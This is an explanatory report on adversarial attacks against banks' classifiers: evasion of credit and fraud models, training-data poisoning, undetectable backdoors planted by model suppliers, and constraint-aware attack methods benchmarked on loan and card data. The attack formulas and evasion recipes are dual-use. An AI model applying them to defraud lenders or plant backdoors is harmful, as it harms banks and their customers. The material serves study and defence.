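# Manipulation of classification models in banking, and how well those models withstand altered inputs

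## The classifiers banks use and who can change their outputs

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Banks use classifiers to approve loans, stop fraudulent payments, read cheques, recognise faces and voices, and predict which products customers want. Applicants, criminals, employees and suppliers can sometimes change these models' outputs by altering either the inputs or the data used to train the models. Robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change, by accident or on purpose.

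Most of these models compute a score from their features, the separate items of information they receive, and software then compares the score with a threshold. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the rule for two classes as F(x) = 1 if f(x) > 1/2 and F(x) = 0 otherwise, where x is the list of features and f(x) is a score between 0 and 1. A bank can set a different threshold, since accepting a bad loan (a false approval) and refusing a good one (a false decline) do not cost the same. Someone who wants a different decision only has to move the score across the threshold. If a lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 10 per cent, an applicant at 12 per cent must lower that estimate by two percentage points to be approved.

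Researchers call the study of such manipulation adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work on spam filters in 2004. Most later research concerned images. Less of it concerned tabular data, the rows of mixed numbers and categories that make up a loan file or a payment record. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on models that use tabular data.

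### From selfie to product offer

When a customer applies for an account on a phone, three classifiers check the application within a few minutes. A document validator uses a photograph of the passport or driving licence to classify the document as genuine or fraudulent. A face matcher compares the customer's selfie with the portrait on the document and produces a similarity score. A liveness check, a type of spoofing countermeasure, estimates whether the camera captured a live person or a mask, printout or screen. If all three results meet their thresholds, the bank opens the account. Otherwise, it refuses the application or passes the case to an employee.

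NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) gives figures for these thresholds. It was written for US government services, so it is more a benchmark for banks than a rule. A face matcher may accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostors and reject at most 1 in 100 genuine applicants. A liveness check must accept fewer than 7 per cent of impersonation attempts, and a document validator may accept up to 1 in 10 fraudulent documents. This last limit matters because a criminal who puts his own portrait on a forged document has a live face that matches it, so of the three classifiers only the validator can detect the fraud. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven validators and found that only one vendor met the target for false acceptances, while a different one met the target for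 false rejections.

When the customer later telephones, a speaker-verification model may compare the voice with a recording from enrolment. Callers who score above the threshold are let through, and the rest face security questions or are passed to an agent. Some banks add a second classifier that decides whether the voice is live or synthetic. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* describes one such voice log-in in 2024 and cites a survey of 24 Brazilian banks in which as many as 75 per cent used face biometrics. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, noted in a case about Halifax that voice recognition does not suit every caller and that some must prove their identity another way. An attacker may prefer that other way, so a strong voice model does not by itself make telephone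 banking secure.

Software that processes photographed cheques uses a classifier with more than two classes. It finds the amount field in the picture and assigns each handwritten character to one of ten digits, with a confidence score for each. The software credits the amount it has read if confidence is above the bank's threshold. Otherwise, a clerk looks at the image.

The loan application usually supplies the widest range of information: income, employment, the amount requested, existing debts, and the credit bureau's record of past repayment. The credit-scoring model uses these to estimate the probability of default, and the lender approves the application, declines it, or refers it to a loan officer. Features that an attacker can change, such as stated income, are called mutable; the bureau record normally is not mutable. Kireev and colleagues, using public data on about 300,000 home-loan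 applicants, assumed that an attacker could change 28 of the 33 features they used, which is generous to the attacker. They also avoided features that depend on one another, whereas the figures in a real loan file have to agree. Dyrmishi and colleagues give two examples of such feasibility constraints: a loan may not exceed a certain share of income, and total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A record that breaks such a rule is invalid, and a simple automatic check can reject it before any model scores it.

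An attacker can change less about a card payment. The fraud detector scores the payment using the amount, device, card type and similar details, and the bank blocks the payment or asks for further proof if the score is above a threshold. In a data set of about 600,000 transactions, Kireev and colleagues let their attacker alter only card type, email domain and device type, because these were the features they could outline a method for changing and estimate the price of doing so.

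The last model decides which products to offer a customer. It uses past transactions, balances and demographic details to score how likely the customer is to want each product, and the bank's app displays the products that score highest or reach a set minimum. Someone who can push one product up the ranking gains across many customers at once, though no customer loses an account over a poor recommendation. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, names the recommendation of wealth products as a likely target for forged user activity, though the experiment it draws on concerned cloud software services.

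### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means altering an input to change a trained model's decision. Kireev and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary fraud detector that uses only two features, amount and device. A criminal starts with a $200 payment sent from an Android phone and changes the values until the detector stops classifying the payment as fraud. The altered record is called an adversarial example. Small changes can be enough because of where models draw the boundary between classes. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a fraudulent payment that passes once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros.

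In tests, researchers limit how much an attacker may change an input, a limit called the perturbation budget. For images, they usually measure it as a numerical distance between the original and the altered version. Kireev and colleagues argue that money is the better unit for payments and loans. A switch from Android to iPhone has no clear numerical size, but it costs money, and the cost affects whether a criminal will attempt it.

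Some changes that flip a decision are honest. An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying has changed both the input and the risk. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask whether an alteration preserves the meaning of the record. Changing "employed" to "unemployed", for example, alters only one field but changes the correct decision. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement and count any feasible change that gets the attacker the desired result within budget. Their approach seems clearly right for card fraud, since changing the phone that sends a payment doesn't change whether the card is stolen. For loans it probably overcounts attacks, because some of the changes would be real improvements in the applicant's finances.

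Poisoning alters the training data so that the model learns something false. In a lending example from Zeng and colleagues, an attacker inverts the default labels on selected past borrowers, and the retrained model then approves risky applicants who resemble them. Their survey also describes an experiment by Kure and colleagues on insurance-claims data. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels at random, which required no knowledge of which records mattered most, cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88 to 47 per cent.

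A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an attacker could add a small pattern to some of the training photographs for a face log-in and label those photographs as one account holder. After training, anyone who shows the pattern gets that person's access. Zeng and colleagues describe a face classification experiment by Kutbi in which such attacks succeeded almost every time and barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. A buyer who checks only ordinary accuracy would therefore have little chance of noticing the backdoor. The experiment did not involve an attack on a bank, and it was Zeng and colleagues who extended the result to bank log-ins.

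An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its parameters and training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries, which may be scores or just decisions. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which a criminal with many stolen cards might manage but a mortgage applicant could not. An attacker can also train a substitute model and develop an attack on it that may work on the bank's model. One of NIST's rules for identity checks limits what a black-box attacker can learn by requiring services to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their stated details were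 accurate.

### Who can reach what

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have: control of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to send it queries. The table shows which of these capabilities four kinds of people around a bank typically have, though a given bank may grant more or less access.

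| Attacker | Inputs | Training data and labels | Model and code | Usual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Own stated details, documents, selfie and voice | Only own later repayment record | None | Black-box, few attempts |
| Outside criminal | Payment details, devices, forged or stolen documents, synthetic media | Indirectly, through false dispute claims or fake accounts | None without a break-in | Black-box, often many attempts |
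| Employee | Details entered for customers; manual corrections | Outcomes recorded for fraud cases and loans | Developers and administrators only | From black-box to white-box, by role |
| Model or data supplier | External data feeds | Often extensive | Extensive for a model supplier | White-box for its own model |

People with different kinds of access can work together to manipulate a model. A backdoor planted through training data needs someone to corrupt the data and someone to present the trigger later, and these may be a supplier's programmer and an outside accomplice. Similarly, NIST says that collusion is possible wherever staff take part in identity checks for account opening, so the service must have controls against insiders. Banks that jointly train a fraud model without sharing customer records also become suppliers to one another. Zeng and colleagues explain that the central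 server in such schemes receives each bank's model updates but may not inspect the data behind them.

### Accuracy and robustness

A model can do well on ordinary cases and badly on slightly altered ones, so performance on each needs to be measured separately. In an invented example, a model classifies 950 of 1,000 loan cases correctly, and an attack then flips 570 of those 950. Kireev and colleagues count only attacks on cases that the model first classified correctly, which gives an attack success rate of 60 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary cases is still 95 per cent, while accuracy under attack is 38 per cent if the 50 original errors stay errors. A study that also counted those 50 as successes would report a success rate of 62 per cent. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 100 per cent only when every attack begins from a correct decision.

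The Department of Homeland Security's test of face matchers shows a gap of this sort in commercial products. The test involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate at an acceptable level. With an increase of that size, a matcher at NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 would accept about 1 impostor in 900. The testers changed which impostors were used without altering any images, and a criminal with several stolen documents can likewise choose one belonging to a demographically similar person.

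Accidental errors also test a model's robustness, as when a customer photographs a cheque in poor light, types an income with a digit missing, or calls from a noisy street. These errors fall in no particular direction, whereas an attacker looks for the direction that helps him, so a model that copes with random noise may still fail against a deliberate change of the same size. Deliberate changes can nevertheless look like accidental ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect log-in details. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal alteration.

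### Fooling a model and fooling a person

Much of what the press calls AI fraud against banks involves no classifier. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, a guide for business customers, describes criminals who clone a senior executive's voice to trick a subordinate into starting a payment. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, treats similar calls, in which synthetic voices pose as trusted organisations, separately from voice spoofing that takes over a customer's account. In an account takeover, the fake voice may have to fool a speaker-verification model or a call-centre agent, and the same recording might work on both. The distinction depends on whether a classifier or a person made the decision the attacker needed, and this report covers only manipulation of classifiers. It excludes cases where a fraudster talks a customer into sending money from her own phone,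 unless someone also shaped the payment to get past the fraud detector.

Fooling software also takes different skills from fooling an employee. An adversarial image can change a model's answer even when a person can clearly see what it shows, while a crude forgery may fool a tired employee but not the software. NIST therefore sets separate requirements for staff who compare faces by eye, including training and a yearly reassessment. The real cases closest to account opening at a bank come from ID.me, a US identity-checking company. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to use masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people to fool the checks that state agencies used for unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man wearing wigs had passed the company's verification with fake driving licences as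 part of a $2.5 million fraud.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can prove that a small change to an input can flip a model's decision, under stated assumptions about the model, but the proof doesn't estimate how often anyone tries. In laboratory experiments, they train a particular model, often on public data, set a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change the input, and count the decisions that flip. The count depends heavily on the budget.

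A bank about to buy a face matcher needs to know only whether that product fails and how often. Tests of commercial systems can show this for the attacks the testers thought to try, but they usually leave out the bank's other controls. Field data, such as loan files and repayment records, are needed to show whether real applicants and loan officers alter their figures, by how much and in response to what. Incident reports and prosecutions can show that a given manipulation happened and what it cost. They are a poor guide to how often manipulation happens, because one that succeeds unnoticed produces no report, and a count like ID.me's includes only the attempts the company recognised.

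## What theory says about small changes that flip a decision

Many credit scores start as a weighted sum. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ over all n features. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, converts z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of z = 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores mean more risk.

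Suppose an applicant can change each feature by at most a small amount ε. To look as safe as possible, she lowers every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raises every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each change takes ε times the size of the weight off the score, so the most she can achieve is

largest fall in z = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial examples on this sum. If each of n features changes by at most ε and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of features. They argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough features, whereas researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of neural networks.

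### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's model uses 200 features, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every weight is +0.1 or −0.1. An applicant has z = 0.15, which gives a default probability of 0.537, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. Each feature she changes by ε = 0.1 in the right direction lowers z by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Features changed | Fall in z | New z | Default probability | Decision |
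|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.537 | Refused |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.512 | Refused |
| 16 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.498 | Approved |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.413 | Approved |
| 200 | 2.00 | −1.85 | 0.136 | Approved |

A threshold of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but few lenders would accept so much risk. If the lender rejects applicants above 10 per cent, an applicant with an estimated default probability of 12 per cent needs z to fall by about 0.205, which in this model requires changing 21 features.

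Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 200 features moved up or down by 0.1 at random, z would typically shift by about 0.14 instead of 2.0. This applicant is so close to the threshold that random errors would still move her across it about one time in seven. They would almost never do so for someone with z = 1.5, a default probability of 0.82, yet a fully directed change would lower that probability to 0.38. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gives little protection against directed changes. A neural network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of their adversarial examples, and a similar network trained on randomly altered images still misclassified 86.2 per cent.

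The applicant needs some idea of which way to change each feature, but she can be wrong about many of them. If she guesses correctly for 120 of the 200 features and wrongly for 80, z still falls by 0.4, and she gets the loan.

The number of features the applicant can change matters more, and a loan file has far fewer features than a photograph, which has thousands of pixels. At the weights used here, changing the 28 features that Kireev and colleagues treated as mutable would lower z by only 0.28. But a model with few features often gives each one more weight, and changing a single feature with a weight of 2 would shift z as much as changing 20 features with weights of 0.1. The effect therefore depends on the total weight of the features the applicant can change. Judging whether a change is small also requires converting it back into money. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000,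 then ε = 0.1 means misstating income by £2,000.

### Two formulas for finding the change

For a weighted sum, anyone who knows the weights can read off the best change. Goodfellow and colleagues extended the idea to other models with the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The altered input is x′, the model's parameters are θ, and the correct class is y. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1, so each feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

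For logistic regression and an applicant who would default, the gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights. Each component has the opposite sign to its weight, so the formula gives the same change as in the loan example, and no other change within the same limits lowers the score further. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single step only approximates the change that lowers the score most.

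The formula maximises the model's error, which isn't always what an applicant wants. An applicant who would repay but faces refusal also wants a lower z, and lowering it makes the model's prediction for her more accurate. An attacker who cares only about approval would therefore reduce the loss for the class "will repay", whether or not they would repay.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this form:

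x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here t counts the steps, x(t) is the input after t steps, α is the step size, L is again the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. If a step takes the input outside the allowed range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the total change to a feature could be 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three, which the projection would reduce to 0.10. In a loan file, S would also have to keep the credit-bureau record fixed and the instalment consistent with the amount, rate and term.

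Mądry and colleagues use the same set to define what a robust model would be. Training should choose the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over all cases of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the attacker's change. If the loss stays low enough even at the worst δ, no allowed change can fool the model. The guarantee covers nothing outside S, so an applicant who invents an employer may simply be making a change that the bank left out.

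Computing that worst δ exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjecture that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better, but concede that rare points with much higher loss may exist. Withstanding this method is therefore a hard test for a model, but it does not prove that the model is safe.

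The linear argument follows from algebra for logistic regression, but it is less certain for neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Their ε was 0.25 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which leaves a digit readable but would be an enormous misstatement of most figures in a loan file. For neural networks, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted its main assumption, that the network behaves linearly around each input. Ordinary inputs and their altered versions lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random ones. The fast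 gradient sign method still fools such networks, so the dispute is about why it works.

Many lenders instead use scores built from decision trees. Such a score changes in jumps and stays flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither formula applies directly. Attackers need other search methods, some of which researchers have tried on credit and card data.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

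Lenders can plan for manipulation too. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which the lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An applicant whose real features are x can then present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y). She chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from refusal to approval is worth 2 to an applicant, so she changes her features only if she can gain approval at a cost of less than 2. The lender knows what these changes cost and tries to make its decisions match the class each applicant belonged to before she changed anything.

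Suppose applicants have scores from 0 to 100, only those who start above 60 will repay, a loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 0.1 per point. Applicants will then raise their scores by almost 20 points if that gets them a loan. If the lender approves applicants from 60 upwards, everyone who started above 40 gets a loan. If it moves the threshold to 80, only those who started above 60 get one, and the lender makes no mistakes. However, some applicants who will repay now have to manipulate their scores to be approved. Someone who starts at 61 spends 1.9 to get a loan worth 2.

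Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently from past cases if the costs are what they call separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

This means the cost is c₂(y), which depends on the features presented, minus c₁(x), which depends on the features the applicant already has, with a minimum of zero. The lender then needs only a threshold on c₂. It should rank applicants by how costly their features are to present, even if less costly features predicted repayment better before anyone gamed them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once the school uses this in admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

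Hardt and colleagues show that, for general costs, even finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. A more immediate problem for a bank is that it has to know the costs. If raising a score costs some applicants 0.2 per point, they will raise theirs by fewer than 10 points, and a threshold of 80 will exclude those who started between 60 and 70. Hardt and colleagues' method still beat a standard classifier when they tested it with incorrect cost assumptions, but the data were spam reviews on a Brazilian social network.

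Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rules stay secret, since they leak and outsiders can learn about them from decisions. Secrecy also means the lender doesn't know what applicants think the rule is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who respond to their own estimate of the rule, and warns that a lender can go wrong by assuming they respond to the real one. In the example above, suppose the lender sets a secret threshold of 80 and applicants think it is 60. Good applicants with scores between 60 and 80 see no reason to change anything, so the lender rejects them.

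### Gaming and real improvement

The original game treats every response as manipulation, which changes an applicant's features but not her chance of repaying. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives the example of people who change how they spread their spending across credit cards to satisfy a bank's score. Paying off the cards, by contrast, also lowers the risk of default.

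In the example, the lender should set the threshold at 80 if applicants gain the extra points by gaming. But if they gain them by repaying debt, and an applicant who reaches 60 becomes as safe as one who started there, the lender should approve from 60. A threshold of 80 would then discourage an applicant at 50 who could reach 60 but not 80, and the lender would lose a good loan.

To decide which case it faces, a lender has to know what causes repayment. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that applicants who move to feature values associated with better outcomes in the original data improve accordingly. That seems reasonable for reducing debt but is clearly wrong for buying books and leaving them unread. A lender can't identify the causes from past loan files alone, since a feature may have predicted repayment only because careful people tended to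 have it.

A lender might also reward improvement in stages, offering small credit products first and mortgages later. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) simulates this arrangement with starting scores drawn from data on FICO, the best-known US credit score. Some simulated borrowers improved honestly at each stage. Others reached the last stage mainly by gaming, and where improvement took a lot of effort and rewards were low, borrowers advanced without much real improvement. Only the starting scores came from real data, so the simulation describes how borrowers would behave under assumed levels of effort and reward.

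### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The results so far assume that nobody tampered with the lender's model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train its loan classifier. The model uses the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. It is accurate enough when the bank tests it on cases that Snoogle has not seen. But Snoogle has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells these alterations as a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer, for example, which final digits to use in the loan amount.

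Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. They prove that Snoogle can plant an undetectable backdoor when the bank only sends queries to the model. The method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Snoogle adds a routine to the honest classifier that checks whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the honest classifier decides them. When the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's decision.

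Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can find an application on which the honest and backdoored models differ, even by studying the code. An inspector might still notice the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

They also give a construction that stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data, though it works only for certain simple networks. One is a random Fourier features model, which has a layer of random weights followed by a layer of trained ones. Snoogle trains the model exactly as instructed and tampers only with the random weights. These look normal but contain a hidden direction, and adding the key to an application reverses the contribution of every random feature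 and therefore the decision. Detecting the tampering would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. However, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

These theorems show that testing alone cannot certify a model as safe. Even if an honest training method always produced perfectly robust models, a dishonest supplier could deliver a model that looked identical but had an adversarial example for every input.

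But such a backdoor is hard to hide in a five-field loan form. A modern digital signature takes hundreds of bits, while the last few digits of a loan amount hold perhaps ten, and a bank can round the amount before scoring it. A scanned document or photograph has far more room. The construction that survives inspection is also weaker than it first appeared. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it covers only networks with one hidden layer, and that in the lattice version someone without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as Snoogle's.

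Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deeper networks. Whoever plants their backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that receives almost the same output. Nobody else can feasibly do this. The network's first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress the input from n numbers to a much smaller number, m. The statistical difference between the honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result therefore suits images better than loan records, which have fewer features. If a model compressed 200 features to 20, the difference would be about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to guarantee that no test could tell the two models apart.

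### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues considered several remedies in 2022. A bank could demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure and generated its random numbers properly, but this works only if the bank already knows how to design the model and the supplier provides the computing power. Training the model a little more may not help, because the supplier can build a network that such training leaves unchanged. The bank could also average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each application, a technique called randomised smoothing. This neutralises changes below a chosen size, but a supplier who knows that size can use larger changes.

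*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further weakness of smoothing. A supplier who wants to help one applicant can corrupt the model's answers for every application close to hers, so that their average is wrong too. The paper proposes running the model on distant cases instead. A backdoored model that is accurate overall must give good answers for most randomly chosen inputs. If the true relationship between features and outcome is close to a straight line, those answers can be used to work out the correct answer for the suspect case.

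The procedure picks two random points on a line through the suspect application. Suppose the model gives scores of 0.30 at a distance of 1 and 0.34 at a distance of 2. Extrapolating back to the application gives 0.26, regardless of the score the model gives it. The procedure repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted scores don't distort the result. This removes the influence of a backdoor without determining whether there was one.

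The conditions are demanding. In the basic version, the features must be spread evenly over their range, which incomes and debts are not, and errors can grow by a factor of up to 20 times the number of features. With 200 features, the supplied model would have to be accurate to within 0.000025 on nearly all inputs to guarantee a final error below 0.1. A refined version cuts this growth sharply if the noise in the real outcomes is harmless. Other versions handle polynomial relationships and some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. But a bank that has thousands of old loan files and knows that a nearly linear model fits them could train its own model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this alternative and count a removal method as useful only if it takes far fewer resources than starting again.

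An attacker who can only corrupt training labels has less power than a supplier like Snoogle. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically protected from discovery. If the training procedure can learn the rule from poisoned examples, a defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. The defender needs full access to the model and as many correctly labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. A bank would have to obtain these examples, most likely by investigating frauds that had already succeeded. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

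## Laboratory attacks on loan and card-transaction data

A loan file mixes amounts, counts, rates and categories, and a small change to one of them can produce a record that no applicant could submit. Images don't have this problem, because all pixels share one scale and a slightly darker pixel still leaves a valid picture. Running an image attack on loan or card data without adapting it therefore shows how easily the model's score moves, but little about what an applicant or a card thief could achieve.

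### How image attacks break a record

A neural network accepts only numbers, so programmers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Under this one-hot encoding, a Visa card could be (1, 0) and a Mastercard (0, 1). An attack designed for images treats these columns like any others, so if it is allowed to change each number by 0.1, it can return (0.9, 0.1), which matches neither card. It might also change three dependants to 2.9, or a 36-month loan to 37.3 months when the lender offers only 36 or 60.

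He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, ran five attacks designed for images on 11 tabular data sets, without imposing any rules on the altered records. None of the data came from a bank, but one set of census records has a similar mix of fields, with six numerical and eight categorical. One-hot encoding turns the categorical fields into 99 columns. Projected gradient descent changed about half of these columns. Changing the category in all eight fields would alter only 16 columns, two for each field, so most of those altered records must have been invalid. Against neural networks, the other four attacks left the categorical fields almost untouched and changed most of the numerical ones.

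The altered records also looked unusual. He and colleagues used a statistical test for outliers that accounts for how fields normally vary together. On the census data, the test flagged nearly all the records from the three attacks that limit the change to each feature separately, which include the fast gradient sign method. It flagged 14 to 46 per cent of those from two attacks that try to keep the total change small. A bank could run a similar test on incoming applications, although it would also flag some honest applicants with unusual finances.

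In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy group the rules a valid record must satisfy into four kinds. Mutability rules specify which fields an attacker can change. Range rules set a field's lowest and highest values, and type rules specify whether it holds a whole number, a decimal or a category. Relation rules link fields to one another.

The best-known relation in a loan file is the formula for the monthly instalment:

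instalment = A · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here A is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to $9,500, because the model treats smaller loans as safer, but leaves the instalment at $332.14. The correct instalment is now $315.54, so a simple check would expose the mismatch.

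### Building the rules into the attack

Researchers can deal with invalid records by running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results afterwards, or by applying the validity rules during the attack's search. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same models with the same perturbation budget. It is a separate work from the survey of financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues.

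They used four public data sets. Lending Club, a US online lender, supplied 1.34 million loans, of which 20 per cent ended in default. IEEE-CIS, which Kireev and colleagues also used, contains 590,540 online payments, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent. Sparkov contains 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6 per cent of them fraudulent. CCFD contains 284,807 card payments, 0.17 per cent of them fraudulent, but its publishers replaced nearly all the original fields with anonymous mathematical combinations of them. Nobody can write meaningful rules for such fields, so CCFD served as a control, and filtering made no difference on it, as expected.

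The main target was a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack was a form of projected gradient descent that took ten steps and could move each numerical feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations.

To build in the rules, Zeng and colleagues repaired the record after every step. On Lending Club data, the software overwrote the instalment with the value that the formula gives for the current amount, rate and term. On card data, it found the largest number in each block of category columns, set it to 1 and set the rest to 0. In a further version they added a mutability mask m, a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each one he can't. The full update is

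x(t+1) = Π_G[ Π_ε( x(t) + m ⊙ Δ(t) ) ]

where Δ(t) is the change the attack proposes at step t, ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, Π_ε brings the result back within the budget, and Π_G repairs the rules. If the attack proposes changing the amount by −0.04, income by +0.04 and the number of credit enquiries by −0.04, and the mask is (1, 1, 0), the change to the enquiries becomes zero. The mask for Lending Club lets a borrower change self-reported fields such as income, loan purpose and amount, and freezes the credit-bureau record and the platform's internal data.

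FraudBench counts feasible flips, which are records that obey every rule and whose predicted class changed. It also reports PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the cases a bank is looking for above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of such cases in the data, which is 0.20 for Lending Club. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Data set | PR-AUC without attack | Unrestricted attack | Rules built in | Rules and mask |
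|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105; 3.7 feasible flips | 0.105; 2,071.0 | 0.105; 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075; 0 feasible flips | 0.079; 93.7 | 0.412; 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005; 0 feasible flips | 0.440; 17.0 | 0.501; 13.0 |

A tester who ran the unrestricted attack on Lending Club data and discarded the invalid records would find only 3.7 successes and might call the model safe. With the same budget, an attacker who respected the instalment formula and the mask would get 2,832.3 successes. The PR-AUC of 0.105 is close to the minimum, since a model that ranked every defaulter as safer than every borrower who repaid would score about 0.11.

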